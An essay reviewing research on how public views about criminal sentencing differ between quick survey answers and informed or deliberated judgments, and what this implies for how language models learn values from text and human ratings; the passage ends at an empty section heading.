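# Raw opinion or informed judgment: what people's views on punishment imply for training AI values

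## What separates a raw opinion from a considered judgment?

A raw opinion is a view that someone gives at once, without case details, balanced information or discussion. A considered judgment is one they give after learning the relevant facts and thinking them over, alone or with others. Criminologists have studied public attitudes to punishment for decades, and their findings depend a good deal on how they ask. In many developed countries the public tells pollsters that courts are too lenient, but many of the same people choose fairly moderate sentences when they read about a particular offender. They sometimes become milder still after discussing crime policy with others. The distinction matters for artificial intelligence because language models, the programs behind chatbots, acquire values from what people write and how they rate answers.

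A pollster asks Ruth, an invented respondent, whether the courts in her area treat criminals too harshly, too leniently or about right, and she immediately says "too leniently". The pollster then describes a man of 24 with no previous convictions who broke into an empty house one afternoon and took a laptop and some jewellery. Ruth gives him eighteen months in prison, half the three-year minimum required by her state's law. *Formation and Change in Lay Evaluations of Criminal Sentencing* (Stalans and Diamond, 1990) reports the same pair of answers from real respondents asked about burglars. If an AI model is to learn about punishment from people like Ruth, which answer should it learn from?

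She knew something about the man when she chose his sentence, so it seems the better guide to her views. But she spent perhaps half a minute on it and discussed it with no one.

### Facts, time and discussion

Getting the facts, taking time to think, and talking with others can each change a person's view without the other two, though writers on public opinion often treat them as one thing.

Facts can do it alone. In the 1980s Anthony Doob and Julian Roberts ran experiments for the Canadian Sentencing Commission in which some people read newspaper reports of real sentencing decisions and others read detailed information from the court hearings. As Sato and Hough (2015), in *Information and punitiveness*, recount, the newspaper readers chose harsher sentences and disapproved more often of the judge's decision. Nobody had to debate anything. (Facts can also leave people where they were, as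 Sato and Hough found with an Irish television audience that watched a re-enacted rape hearing.)

The effect of thinking without new information or discussion is less clear. In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) used a telephone survey of Americans on job guarantees, public services and aid to Black Americans. Half the respondents answered in the usual way, and the other half first had to say what came to mind about the main ideas in each question. Among politically well-informed people, thinking first roughly doubled the strength of the link between their answers and their general outlook on social welfare. Among the least informed, it did not strengthen the link and may have weakened it. It also did not make answers more stable when interviewers called back a month later. The comparison is flawed because interviewers explicitly gave only the first group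 the option to say they had no interest in the issue, and many of the less informed took it. Still, Zaller and Feldman take seriously the psychologist Tim Wilson's explanation that people who must give reasons rely too much on what they can put into words and neglect what they feel, so their answers can represent them less accurately.

In a discussion, people hear each other's opinions as well as facts. Someone may move towards a longer sentence after learning only that the rest of the group wants one. Some groups settle on a harsher penalty than their typical member chose alone, a pattern known as a severity shift, and this can happen even when no one supplies a new fact.

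Deliberation, as researchers use the word, mixes all of these. It is structured discussion in which people exchange reasons, usually with balanced briefing material and a moderator. Its best-known form is the deliberative poll, in which organisers survey a random sample, send out briefings, bring people together to talk in small groups and question experts, and then repeat the survey. In *Considered Opinions*, Luskin, Fishkin and Jowell describe the first one, held over a weekend in Manchester in 1994 on the subject of crime. They distinguish gains in involvement, thought and information, and concentrate on information partly because it is the easiest to measure. They treat everything from the invitation to the final questionnaire as one large treatment, including conversations in the bar and the weeks beforehand, when many participants had already begun to follow the news more closely. People's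 views do change after such a weekend, but the design cannot by itself show which part of the treatment changed them.

How people relate to the question may also matter. In *A matter of judgement*, Indermaur, Roberts and colleagues (2012) randomly assigned people either to a session combining information with deliberation or to a control group. They attributed the immediate changes in attitude to a change in how respondents related to the task. Someone who feels responsible for a decision may answer differently from someone complaining to a pollster, even if both know the same things.

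### Why the same person gives different answers

Ruth might also have answered differently on another day. Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964) describes interviews that put the same policy questions to the same Americans at intervals of about two years. On a typical question, only about thirteen people in twenty took the same side in two consecutive interviews, compared with the ten expected if everyone had tossed a coin.

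Answers from the first interview predicted answers in the third just as well as answers from the second did. If people had been changing their minds gradually, the first interview should have predicted the third less well. Converse concluded that a core of people had fixed views, while most of the others answered more or less at random. Political scientists use the term non-attitudes for answers from people who have no real view but pick an option anyway. On one question, about the roles of government and private business in areas such as housing and electricity, Converse's account fitted the data almost perfectly, and fewer than one American in five seemed to hold a settled view.

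However, none of the eight issues Converse tracked was about crime, and the other seven fitted less neatly. People also gave much steadier answers about issues they had raised unprompted. Many people raise crime unprompted, so it would be rash to dismiss complaints about lenient courts as non-attitudes.

Zaller and Feldman offer an explanation that fits Ruth better. They found about as much instability, with only 45 to 55 percent of people repeating an answer after six months. But they argue that most people have too many views on an issue, not too few. People hold a mixture of "considerations", meaning reasons for favouring one side or the other. A survey question brings a few of these to mind, especially those the person has thought about recently, and the answer is roughly their average. One respondent, a teacher, gave opposite but sincere answers a month apart. The teacher first wanted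 more government spending because schools were in crisis, then wanted cuts because government had grown too big, and did not mention schools the second time.

The order of questions can also change people's answers. In a Cold War experiment that Zaller and Feldman cite, 37 percent of Americans said they would admit communist reporters to the United States. The figure was 73 percent when interviewers first asked whether American reporters should be allowed into Russia. Ruth's general answer may draw on a repeat offender she saw on the news, while the sentence she chooses may draw on the thought of a young man with a clean record. On this theory, an opinion is a spread of possible answers around a centre, and a single survey response is one draw from that spread.

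Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, dispute much of this. They asked people the same either-or questions twice in one questionnaire, with a few similar questions in between so that people wouldn't notice the repeat. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23 percent changed their answer within minutes. Better wording made no clear difference, and putting the same lead-in before both questions, which should bring the same considerations to mind, hardly helped. Jenke and King attribute much of the instability to randomness in human choice itself. Their questions were mostly about candidates and policies, not sentences for offenders, but if they are right, considered judgments will vary too, and a changed answer doesn't by itself show a lack of thought.

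Randomness cannot explain everything about Ruth, though. Random answers spread across the options and move a poll towards an even split, so they cannot produce a large majority for tougher courts. Something must influence many people in the same way. A plausible explanation is that most of them think of similar crimes, the ones that make the news.

### Two measures of a punitive attitude

A punitive attitude is a preference for more severe punishment. Researchers measure it either by asking general questions, such as whether courts are too lenient, or by describing a case and asking what sentence the offender should get.

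The U.S. Sentencing Commission writes sentencing guidelines for the federal courts. Its *Study Methodology* (1997), which sets out the design of a national survey, argues for giving respondents descriptions of specific crimes. According to the Commission's researchers, the proper reply to a question about the right sentence for bank robbery is "It depends!" A respondent might want a long sentence for someone who smuggles migrants for profit and a short one for someone who smuggles in a relative. If the question leaves out the motive, the respondent has to guess it.

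The researchers had a computer generate short case descriptions, or vignettes, by combining features at random: the crime, the sum stolen or the weapon where relevant, and usually the offender's record, family, job and sex. Each respondent read forty vignettes and chose probation, a prison term of a stated length, or death for each. Because the features varied independently, the researchers could work out how much each one affected the sentence, which they could not learn from a general question. If cases with a gun drew sentences two years longer on average than cases without one, respondents gave the gun a weight of two years.

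Comparing the two measures does not show that people are less punitive than they claim. Someone who calls courts "too lenient" is comparing the sentences they want with the sentences they believe courts give. Suppose Ruth wrongly believes that burglars usually get probation. If she chooses eighteen months for a burglar, she is being tougher than she thinks the courts are, so her two answers are consistent. Such mistakes are common. Sato and Hough note that earlier research found that the public tends to underestimate how severe sentences are. The general question also leaves Ruth to picture her own criminal, who may be an armed robber. And one measure gives a percentage of people while the other gives months in prison, so the results can't be converted into a common unit.

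A fairer test would compare the sentence people choose for a case with the one a court would impose, or keep the question the same and vary what respondents know. Even then, the sentence someone chooses for a described case is not necessarily a considered judgment. Someone working through forty vignettes in one sitting has facts but little time for each and no discussion, so the answer falls somewhere between a raw opinion and a considered judgment.

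### How a language model acquires values

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word fragment. In pretraining, the first stage of its training, developers run the model on very large amounts of text, much of it from the internet, and adjust its internal settings to improve its predictions. Developers don't label which opinions are right at this stage. To predict the text well, the model has to capture both what people tend to write in online arguments about a burglar and how judges reason in appeal judgments, and the finished model can reproduce either.

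Post-training shapes which of these patterns appears when the model answers a question. Developers give the model examples of good answers. They also collect preference ratings, in which a person compares two or more answers to the same request and picks the better one. Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on the method, that this works partly because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The ratings are only relative, so the answer a rater picks may still be wrong.

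Developers cannot ask a person about every answer a language model might give, so they train a second model, the reward model, to score answers by predicting what raters would prefer. They then train the language model further to favour answers that score well.

Much of a rater's opinion is lost when it is recorded as a choice between answers. One rater may prefer a stern answer about burglary because it is stern, and another because it is clearly written, but the record of their choices looks the same. Lambert's *The Nature of Preferences* describes reward modelling as reducing many dimensions of preference to a single number, and adds that preferences drift, even while a rater works through a long batch. AI models now supply some of the ratings as well, and outsiders do not know the mix of human and AI ratings behind the latest systems.

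Developers increasingly also use a document of written principles, often called a constitution, that sets out how the model should behave. They can use it to produce training examples or have a model judge answers against it. The drafters have usually thought about what they wrote, so a constitution is closer to a considered judgment than a quick rating is, though the judgment is theirs and not necessarily the public's.

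Ruth's complaint about the courts could enter a model through something she posted online, her preference for the sterner of two answers, or an assumption made by whoever drafts the principles.

### The inference and its steps

People change their views on punishment when they learn more and deliberate, so models trained on raw opinion may learn values that people would not endorse on reflection. This inference depends on four steps, and each needs its own evidence.

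1. Movement: people's preferred punishments shift when they get facts, time or discussion, and shift consistently enough that the raw opinion misleads. If some cases make informed people milder and others make them harsher, no single correction will do.
2. Exposure: the text and ratings that developers use really do carry the public's raw opinion. Online comment may come from an unusual minority, and ratings may record a taste in prose more than a view of justice.
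3. Uptake: models absorb these views and express them. Post-training could instead mute them, or even reverse them.
4. Endorsement: people would stand by the later view, and it deserves more authority than the first. Sato and Hough draw the opposite caution from a Scottish survey, that punitive reactions to the news are no less real than opinions formed after deliberation.

Endorsement is the step that survey evidence is least able to settle. In the experiment by Indermaur and colleagues, the changes in participants' attitudes had disappeared nine months later, and it is not obvious which of their two views they would call their own. A developer who accepted all four steps would also need a source of considered judgments, either people who have done the reflecting or a model that imitates it.

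## Do people choose milder sentences when they know the case?

In most experiments, people who learn about a case in detail tend to choose milder sentences than people who read a short news story about it, or at least complain less about the judge's sentence. The effect looks strongest for property crime and weakest for sexual offences.

Writers on the subject often treat three separate findings as one. Suppose Ruth reads a brief news item about the burglar and would give him three years, then reads the court file and lowers that to eighteen months. She has become milder, but if the judge gave him a year, she is still harsher than the judge. After reading the judge's reasons, she may accept a year as fair enough, even though she would have chosen more herself. People can therefore choose milder sentences and still want more than the courts give, and their opinion of judges can improve even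 if the sentence they would choose stays the same.

The only direct test of whether people's raw opinion was misleading is whether they choose a different sentence once they know the case. How their choices compare with judges' sentences also depends on how severe the local courts are, and people's satisfaction with a judge may reflect trust as much as their views on punishment.

### The newspaper and the transcript

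The most cited experiments are Canadian and compare news reports with court records. *Sentencing and Public Opinion* (Roberts and Doob, 1989) gives figures for one in which people were randomly assigned to read either a newspaper story or a summary of the hearing's transcript. Both texts were about 1,700 words long and covered the crime and the offender's criminal record. The judge had imposed a sentence of twenty-one months for assault causing bodily harm. Of those who read the newspaper story, 63 percent thought the sentence too lenient, compared with 19 percent of those who read the transcript summary. More than half of the summary's readers leaned towards calling it too harsh. The newspaper's readers also thought worse of the offender and the judge, and rated the offence as more serious.

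That is a very large difference for two texts about the same man. The texts were the same length, so the difference must come from which details the reporter selected and how the story presented them. Since everyone read only one version, we can't tell from this result whether the court record made people milder or the newspaper made them harsher.

*News Media Influences on Public Views of Sentencing* (Roberts and Doob, 1990), published a year later, reports this experiment and two others. In one, people read the sentencing stories that Toronto newspapers printed in one week. The stories were short and seldom explained the judge's reasoning, yet readers felt confident judging the sentences and thought most of them too lenient. In the other, people read different newspapers' accounts of the same hearing, and their opinion of the sentence varied with the newspaper. Roberts and Doob repeated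 the comparison between news story and transcript with other offences and groups of people in Ontario, and got the same result.

Roberts and Doob also compared the public with the courts without describing any case. Pollsters asked national samples of more than 1,000 Canadians what percentage of people convicted of each of ten crimes should go to prison. The answers averaged 66 percent, and the courts' actual rate averaged 67 percent. Given the number of people convicted of each crime, the public's percentages would have sent 81,863 offenders to prison over the period studied, compared with the 92,415 the courts sent. Yet in a 1987 Gallup poll, 78 percent of Canadians said that sentences were not severe enough.

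Canadians wanted about as much imprisonment overall as the courts already imposed, but for different offenders. The public wanted prison for 64 percent of robbers, while the courts imprisoned 92 percent. For assaulting a police officer, the public wanted prison for 71 percent of offenders and the courts imprisoned 46 percent. The public's ranking of the ten offences bore no reliable relation to the courts' ranking. Respondents were given only the name of each crime, so their agreement with the courts on the total can't have come from knowledge of individual cases.

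### Burglars in Illinois

Ruth's two answers come from a burglary study by Stalans and Diamond, who questioned 179 passengers on a commuter train to Chicago and 132 people who had reported for jury duty. About two thirds of the passengers said Illinois judges were too lenient with burglars, as did a slightly smaller share of the jurors.

The passengers then sentenced a 20-year-old man who had stolen a $900 television, ruined it by leaving it in the rain, and tried to sell it to a pawnbroker. He had one previous conviction, for theft, and worked part time as a waiter while studying for his high school diploma. State law required at least four years, of which he would serve two. Only 10.6 percent of the passengers gave him that much prison time. About 39 percent kept him out of custody, and another 39 percent chose probation with a few months in a local jail.

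When the same passengers were asked about "the typical burglary" instead, 26 percent gave the offender at least the legal minimum. So people were milder towards a man they knew something about than towards the burglar they imagined. But Stalans and Diamond had picked a fairly sympathetic man. Critics in Illinois also already attacked the legal minimum as too harsh, so people who chose a lower sentence were not necessarily lenient.

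Their second study tested whether the choice of case matters. Some 209 psychology students rated Illinois judges on a seven-point scale, on which 4 meant "about right" and lower numbers meant too lenient. Five weeks later each student learned the legal range for burglary, four to fifteen years, and read one case, which the researchers described as typical. At random, some got a remorseful welder with two small children who had stolen a stereo. Others got one of a gang of four, a man with seven felony convictions who had ransacked a house and refused treatment for alcoholism. (Stalans and Diamond used a second pair of cases as well, with the same result.)

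On a seven-point scale, students who read the milder case moved from 3.18 to 3.64, closer to "about right", while those who read the severe case stayed at 3.18. All the students had received detailed facts about an offender and learned that the law required at least four years, but only those who read about the sympathetic offender changed their view of judges. The change was less than half a point, and the ratings measured satisfaction with the courts, not the sentence the students would impose.

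### The same file for judges and public

*Bridging the gap between judges and the public?* (2007), a Dutch study by De Keijser, van Koppen and Elffers, made a fairer comparison by giving judges and the public the same case materials. The researchers surveyed 2,127 members of the public, then ran one sentencing experiment with 180 criminal court judges and another with 917 members of the public.

De Keijser and colleagues tested the predictions that lay people with the full case file would choose the same sentences as judges, and that those who saw only a short newspaper report would be much harsher than those with the file. The newspaper readers were much harsher, as predicted. But lay people with the full file were still much more punitive than judges who had read the same file.

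In Leiden University's *The public’s view of punishment*, De Keijser adds that sentences fall further when lay people can also put questions to experts and judges, and still do not come down to the judges' level. He warns that the effect is short-lived. In research from other countries, people who had learned about court cases thought in a more nuanced way about sentencing in general, but the change had worn off two months later. Nor did it help to bring the courtroom into the newspaper. The *Brabants Dagblad*, a regional daily, sent panels of readers to trials and printed their impressions. Afterwards its readers' attitudes were no different from those of readers of a newspaper in the neighbouring province, which had run no such series. (The dose was small, at twenty articles in a year.)

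The Dutch and Canadian results are compatible because "milder than the judge" depends on what judges in each country impose. The same eighteen months from Ruth would be lenient in a state that requires four years and severe in a country where a first-time burglar usually gets community service. In both countries, people choose milder sentences, or object less, when they have the court's version of events.

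Kääriäinen (2018), in *Knowledge, punitive attitudes and punitive gap*, also gave identical written cases to the public and to judges, with 1,251 people and 192 district court judges taking part in Finland. Finns who knew more about crime and the justice system had milder attitudes. But they may differ from other Finns in other ways too, so only an experiment can show whether the knowledge itself made them milder.

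### Two Scottish surveys

Hutton (2005), in *Beyond Populist Punitiveness?*, drew on Scottish research from 2002 that used several methods. People were punitive when they answered general questions about the justice system, but less punitive about individual cases and more satisfied with the sentences. Hutton concluded that public opinion on punishment is "contradictory and fragile", and that survey methods are not neutral instruments for collecting existing opinions.

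The same split appeared more than twenty years later. *Public Perceptions of Sentencing* (Hockaday, Lemesheva and colleagues, 2025) reports a national survey for the Scottish Sentencing Council, which drafts Scotland's sentencing guidelines. Sixty percent of respondents thought sentences were too lenient, up from 56 percent in 2019. Yet most chose a penalty short of prison, such as a community sentence, for two described cases of domestic abuse. One was a single assault in which a man or woman pushed and injured a partner. The other was a pattern of coercive control, meaning sustained domination of a partner. More respondents wanted prison for the coercive control than for the assault.

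According to Scottish Legal News' *National survey reveals public attitudes to sentencing in Scotland*, the sample of around 1,000 people was representative, but the comparison is again between two different kinds of question. The survey also cannot show whether respondents were milder than Scottish judges, because official statistics do not break sentences down in enough detail. On average, respondents thought Scottish courts used prison more often than the courts actually do, which does not fit well with the idea that people call courts lenient because they underestimate their severity.

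### Would a few paragraphs be enough?

Few people will ever read a court file. In four survey experiments with 1,778 Dutch participants, Grimmelikhuijsen and Van den Bos (*Specifying the information effect*, 2020) tested whether something closer to a press release would be enough.

Most of the experiments used a real type of case that readily provokes anger. A 31-year-old driver had caused an accident in which two people died, and the court gave him a suspended prison sentence of six months and 240 hours of community service. In the first experiment, one group read only these facts, plus directions for courthouse visitors to make the text as long as the other group's. The other group also read how courts weigh blame in traffic cases, what the national guidelines recommend, that this driver had misjudged a merge in a split second, and that he had no earlier traffic offences. The second experiment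 added an exercise in which some participants imagined how a judge prepares for a hearing and others imagined a judge's journey to work.

The third experiment split the explanation into parts, so different groups learned about the procedure, the mitigating circumstances or the details of the crash. The last experiment used a different case, in which a court had sentenced a drunk, speeding driver to three years in prison. As a point of reference, some participants also read that three years is extraordinarily high for a traffic offence.

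These short additions generally left people less angry and disappointed and more content with the sentence, and sometimes raised their trust in the judges. Explanations of procedure and points of reference had sizable effects. But Grimmelikhuijsen and Van den Bos measured people's feelings and trust in response to a sentence that a court had already passed, so the experiments leave open whether so little information changes the punishment people would choose. Someone who is less angry about a six-month suspended sentence may still think the offender should have gone to prison for two years.

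### People who heard the whole case

At the other extreme, participants in Lovegrove's (2011) *Putting the Offender Back into Sentencing* knew nearly as much about each case as the judge. Judges presented four real cases, involving six offenders, to more than 470 people in 32 groups around the Australian state of Victoria. Participants first chose sentences on their own and then discussed the judges' sentences together. They accepted many of the offenders' personal circumstances as reasons for a lighter sentence, including facts that bore on blame, the prospects of reform and mercy. Earlier research had suggested that the public cares little about such circumstances, especially in serious cases. Lovegrove suspects that the results differ because of how researchers present the offender, and that people respond differently when they feel they are dealing with a real person and that their answer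 counts.

Jurors deal with a real person, whom they have seen in court for days while hearing the evidence, but in Australia, as in most places, the judge decides the sentence. Warner and colleagues asked jurors what sentence they would choose in the Tasmanian Jury Sentencing Study, reported in *Public judgement on sentencing*. For two years from September 2007, judges in Tasmania invited every jury that returned a guilty verdict to stay and hear the lawyers' arguments about the sentence. Before the judge announced a decision, the jurors who stayed wrote down their own, choosing from a list of penalties that the researchers had designed to remind them of alternatives to prison.

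The study gathered answers from 698 jurors in 138 trials. Of these jurors, 52 percent chose a milder sentence than the judge later imposed, and 44 percent chose a harsher one. Warner and colleagues cite this result in calling the punitive public a myth. A more cautious reading is that informed citizens differ from the judge in both directions, with a modest lean towards leniency. Only 36 percent of eligible jurors took part, the response rate was much higher in Hobart than in Burnie, and the list of alternatives may have steered some jurors away from prison.

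The researchers then posted the judge's sentencing remarks, a booklet of facts about crime and a second questionnaire to jurors who were willing to continue, and 445 replied. Nine in ten called the judge's sentence appropriate, though half of those said only "fairly appropriate". When asked what the sentence should have been, more than a third of all respondents still wanted something more severe, so some of those who called the sentence appropriate would have preferred a harsher one.

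After reading the judge's decision and remarks, lenient jurors also seem to have accepted the judge's sentence more often than harsh jurors did. Only 18 percent of those whose own sentence had been milder than the judge's still wanted a milder one, while 57 percent of those whose sentence had been harsher still wanted a harsher one.

A second Australian jury study, in Victoria, had results in the same direction as the Tasmanian one. Before the study was published, Bega District News' *Court result anger constant but deserved* reported that 62 percent of jurors were more lenient than the judge and that jurors' sentences were twelve months shorter on average.

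Jury studies use real defendants and unusually well-informed citizens, so they are the strongest evidence that such citizens are no harsher than the courts, at least in these two states. They are weaker evidence that knowledge made anyone milder, because the Tasmanian jurors first recorded their preferred sentences after the trial. Nobody knows what the same jurors would have chosen if they had only read about the case in the news.

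### The Irish television audience

In 2007 Ireland's national broadcaster, RTÉ, ran the experiment that fits the pattern least well. Critics had been attacking several lenient sentences, including some for rape, and the producers of the current affairs programme *Prime Time* wanted to find out whether judges were out of touch. Mike Hough advised them and later wrote up the results with Sato in *Information and punitiveness*.

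A market research company recruited 104 people for a full day in a television studio. A presenter read them a newspaper-style account of a crime. A man had followed a young woman as she walked home at night, threatened her with what he said was a knife, beaten her badly, raped her and taken her phone. The participants then wrote down the sentence they would give.

Actors then performed key parts of the real hearing from the transcripts. A police sergeant described the facts in detail. The victim read the statement she had prepared for the court, which described severe trauma and mentioned her strong religious faith. Before the attack, she had been thinking of taking holy orders. The defendant's lawyer then questioned him, and he apologised at length. The audience heard that he was previously of good character, had been sexually abused as a child and bullied at school, and was in treatment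 for depression and alcohol addiction. The judge summed up, and the audience chose again before he passed sentence.

The median sentence was ten years both before and after the re-enactment, and everyone chose imprisonment both times. The share choosing a life sentence fell by five percentage points and the share choosing a fixed term of twelve years or more rose by three, but these changes could easily be chance in a group of this size. Sato and Hough had only totals for the whole audience, so they could not tell whether some people chose milder sentences afterwards while others chose harsher ones.

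The actor playing the judge then announced the real sentence of six years, with the last eighteen months suspended. About 56 percent of the Irish audience called it much too lenient, and another 26 percent called it a bit too lenient. Over the day, the share who said judges do a poor or very poor job rose from 28 to 54 percent. According to Sato and Hough, the audience gave its second opinion of judges in a questionnaire before hearing the sentence, so the sentence may not have caused that rise. In Tasmania, opinion had moved in the judges' favour, with the share of jurors who thought judges were in touch with public opinion rising from 70 to 83 percent.

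Sato and Hough consider three kinds of explanation, one of which is that the experiment was faulty. There was no comparison group, and audience members may have responded to what they took to be the producers' agenda. They learned little about the available sentences or about release from prison, and had hardly any time for discussion. The acting may also have influenced them. Sato and Hough found the defendant rather unlikeable and the judge lacking in gravitas, and nobody involved knew whether the real men had come across that way.

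Another possibility is that the result was valid but specific to that audience and that week. Just before the recording, another rape case had made headlines, and commentators had condemned the sentence. The audience was also more worried about crime than the general public. In the audience, 99 percent were concerned about crime, compared with 85 percent in a national poll, and 90 percent thought crime was rising, compared with 69 percent. People willing to give up a day to talk about sentencing may hold firmer views on it than most people do.

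The remaining possibility is that the audience's response was real and would recur. Many people may want a long sentence when the victim is vulnerable and the violence severe. More information about a crime doesn't always favour the offender, and here the victim's statement may have cancelled out everything the audience learned about the defendant's childhood.

The Irish audience also started from a different point, which would reduce any effect. In Illinois, the comparison was between one particular burglar and burglars in general. The Irish audience first heard about a particular, brutal rape in some detail, so its first answer was already about a specific case. The re-enactment could only test whether further facts, for and against the man, would change that answer.

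One experiment with these flaws cannot overturn the Canadian and Dutch results, which rest on larger samples or on random assignment. But Sato and Hough did not publish it until about seven years after the recording, partly because the weaknesses of the design had made the article a low priority, and they say it nearly went unpublished. Other studies in which people did not choose milder sentences may remain unpublished, which is a reason to treat the published record with some care.

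### How much the offence matters

Sato and Hough suspect that information stops moderating people's views when victims are vulnerable, the violence is serious and gratuitous, or the motive is sexual. They note that much of the research that found a softening dealt with lesser crimes such as burglary, but concede that added information has also softened attitudes in many very serious cases. Stalans and Diamond cite an example from 1978 work by Phoebe Ellsworth, in which 66 percent of respondents supported capital punishment in the abstract, but only 15 percent did when given a detailed case.

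The Tasmanian study allows the best comparison between offences, because it included whatever cases came to trial. In property cases, jurors were more than twice as likely to prefer a milder sentence than the judge's as a harsher one. In cases of violence, sex and drugs, they divided almost evenly. In the second questionnaire, jurors also gave their general opinion of sentences for all four types of crime, which Warner and colleagues could compare with the jurors' opinion of the sentence in their own trial.

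| Type of offence | Said sentences in general are too lenient | Wanted a harsher sentence in their own case |
|---|---|---|
| Violence | 66% | 35% |
| Sex | 70% | 46% |
| Property | 46% | 28% |
| Drugs | 49% | 46% |

The left-hand figures cover everyone who returned the second questionnaire and the right-hand ones only jurors in that type of trial, so the gaps are approximate. When Warner and colleagues limited the general question to jurors who had sat on the same type of case, the gap remained for sexual offences, shrank for violence and nearly disappeared for property crime, where many jurors had come to think that sentences in general were about right. Some jurors in rape and assault trials were satisfied with their own judge's sentence but still believed that other judges were too soft.

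Even for sexual offences, people who know the case judge the sentence differently from what their general complaint about sentencing would suggest. But nearly half of these very well-informed people still want more punishment than the court gave. A model that assumed people only want harsher sentences because they are uninformed would misrepresent them.

The drug cases are more surprising. Jurors were about as likely to want a harsher sentence for the person they had convicted as to say that drug sentences in general are too lenient, even though these cases generally didn't involve testimony from a victim of violence. The jurors had heard the evidence and read the judge's reasons, and many of them may disagree with the courts about how seriously to take drug offences.

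## Does discussing punishment together make people less punitive?

Organised discussions of crime policy have tended to leave people somewhat less punitive, although the change may not last. Some mock juries, however, have settled on harsher penalties than their members first wanted. The effect seems to depend on what the group has to decide and on which way its members already lean.

### A weekend in Manchester

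The first deliberative poll, in April 1994, began with an ordinary survey of 869 registered voters across Britain, with a response rate of 74 percent. Interviewers invited them to spend a weekend in Manchester a few weeks later discussing what to do about crime. The organisers offered £50, a good hotel, a tour of Granada's television studios and the chance to question politicians, and 301 people came. Luskin and colleagues found significant differences between those who came and those who stayed at home on only 14 of 102 measures, and most of the differences were small. The participants knew rather more about law and politics to begin with.

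*The Independent*, a national newspaper, drafted the briefing materials and provided the moderators. On Friday evening the participants had a 45-minute welcome and watched a short documentary. On Saturday they talked in small groups for three and a half hours, questioned panels of experts for three hours, and went back to their groups for another hour. On Sunday they questioned MPs from the three main parties for two hours and spent a last hour in their groups. Then they filled in the same questionnaire they had completed weeks earlier.

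The average answer moved significantly on twelve of the sixteen questions about punishment, each time in the less punitive direction. These are some of the averages, on scales where 5 means the strongest support. The question about child burglars comes from a separate set on young offenders.

| Proposal | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stiffer sentences generally | 4.18 | 3.79 |
| Send more offenders to prison | 3.68 | 3.19 |
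| Send only dangerous criminals to prison | 3.07 | 3.44 |
| Life sentences for all murderers | 4.33 | 3.99 |
| Just warn a child who commits a first burglary | 3.24 | 3.60 |
| Make prison life tougher | 3.87 | 3.88 |
| Death penalty for some crimes | 3.80 | 3.79 |

Participants on the whole still wanted tougher courts afterward, but less strongly than before. Their average answer on stiffer sentences was 3.79, well above the neutral 3. Luskin and colleagues also combined the punishment questions into an index from 0 to 1, and its average fell from 0.60 to 0.54.

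The participants changed their minds more about who should go to prison than about how harsh the worst penalties should be. They became less keen on imprisoning more offenders and on automatically giving every murderer a life sentence. But they still wanted the death penalty back for some crimes, harsher prison conditions, and life sentences that last until death. They also grew more protective of people accused of crimes. For example, support for the right to stay silent under police questioning rose from 2.81 to 3.19.

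The average answer on the death penalty held steady because individual changes cancelled out: 42 percent of participants gave a different answer the second time, and 8 percent switched sides. On whether to imprison only dangerous criminals, 29 percent switched sides. Some of these changes would have happened without the weekend, since Jenke and King found people changing their answers to repeated questions within minutes. But such random changes should leave the average roughly the same, so the shifts in the averages are better evidence that the weekend had an effect.

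### What the weekend cannot show

The organisers did not randomly assign people to attend or stay at home, and they did not interview the non-participants again afterwards. If something in the news had made the whole country less punitive that month, the results would have looked the same. Luskin and colleagues think this very unlikely, because they saw nothing obvious in the media that could have caused such a change.

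Participants who knew more by the end had also moved further. On the punishment index, a participant who answered all seven factual questions correctly moved further than one who answered none correctly, by about 7.5 percent of the scale. This is consistent with learning as a cause, but the organisers did not assign knowledge at random either, so the people who learned most may have been more engaged or readier to change their minds. Knowledge, together with the distance between a participant's starting view and the group's average, accounted for only about 8 percent of the variation in how far people moved on punishment.

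Later deliberative polls on other subjects did have comparison groups. In 2009, 348 people from across the European Union spent three days near Brussels discussing immigration and climate change. Sanders (2012), in *The Effects of Deliberative Polling in an EU-wide Experiment*, compared them with 729 people who were interviewed at about the same times but did not attend. The participants became more liberal on immigration, greener on climate change and more favourable to the EU, while the comparison group did not change in this way. Such an event can therefore move opinion beyond any general trend. But people who volunteer to give up a weekend, as the participants did, may be easier to persuade.

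Sanders also tested five explanations for why the participants changed: the kind of people who came, what they learned, the quality of the discussion, pressure to conform, and the influence of others at the event, such as the experts and politicians. None was satisfactory. Different factors seemed to affect different people on different subjects, so the link with knowledge found in Manchester looks less like a general rule.

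### Did the change last?

Researchers interviewed the Manchester participants again about ten months after the weekend. Hough and Park (2002), in *How Malleable Are Attitudes to Crime and Punishment?*, analysed the poll and concluded that attitudes to punishment can change when people learn more about the issues. According to *Information and punitiveness*, which Hough co-wrote, their chapter showed that the less punitive attitudes had lasted for many months. But like the original poll, the follow-up had no control group, so the researchers could not separate a lasting effect of the weekend from a change in public mood.

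The Australian experiment by Indermaur and colleagues did have a control group. Before and after the session, the researchers measured general punitiveness, confidence in the courts, and acceptance of alternatives to prison.

All three changed significantly at first, but by the nine-month follow-up the two groups no longer differed significantly. Indermaur and colleagues concluded that there was still no solid evidence of lasting changes in attitude, and that governments should think less about educating the public and more about how to involve people in decisions on punishment.

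The British and Australian results conflict, and the Australian design deserves more weight because it had a control group. The British finding could still be right, because the Manchester participants had a whole weekend, weeks of anticipation and the prospect of appearing on television, and may have paid more attention to crime policy for months afterwards. Sanders's participants still differed from the comparison group when interviewers called them in August, over two months after the event, but that event was about immigration and climate change, not punishment. The Australian result fits De Keijser's warning that such effects are short-lived.

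An opinion formed in discussion was not necessarily shallow just because it fades. Suppose Ruth leaves a session willing to give burglars community service, but by the following spring she again favors three years in prison. She may never have been fully convinced. Or she may have forgotten most of what she heard while still reading a crime story every morning, so the news had longer to influence her than the session did.

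Smaller discussions in Australia, part of a wider project on sentencing and public confidence, had similar immediate results. *Measuring the effects of small group deliberation on public attitudes towards sentencing* reports that participants became less punitive and more confident in the courts, but it also describes several practical and methodological difficulties. In *Sentencing and public confidence in Australia*, Mackenzie and Gelb (2015) found that when such groups discussed mandatory sentences and alternatives to prison, participants were concerned on both subjects that judges should be able to fit the sentence to the circumstances of each case. The same concern may explain why people in Manchester became less keen on automatic life sentences while still wanting the death penalty for some murders.

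### When discussion raises the penalty

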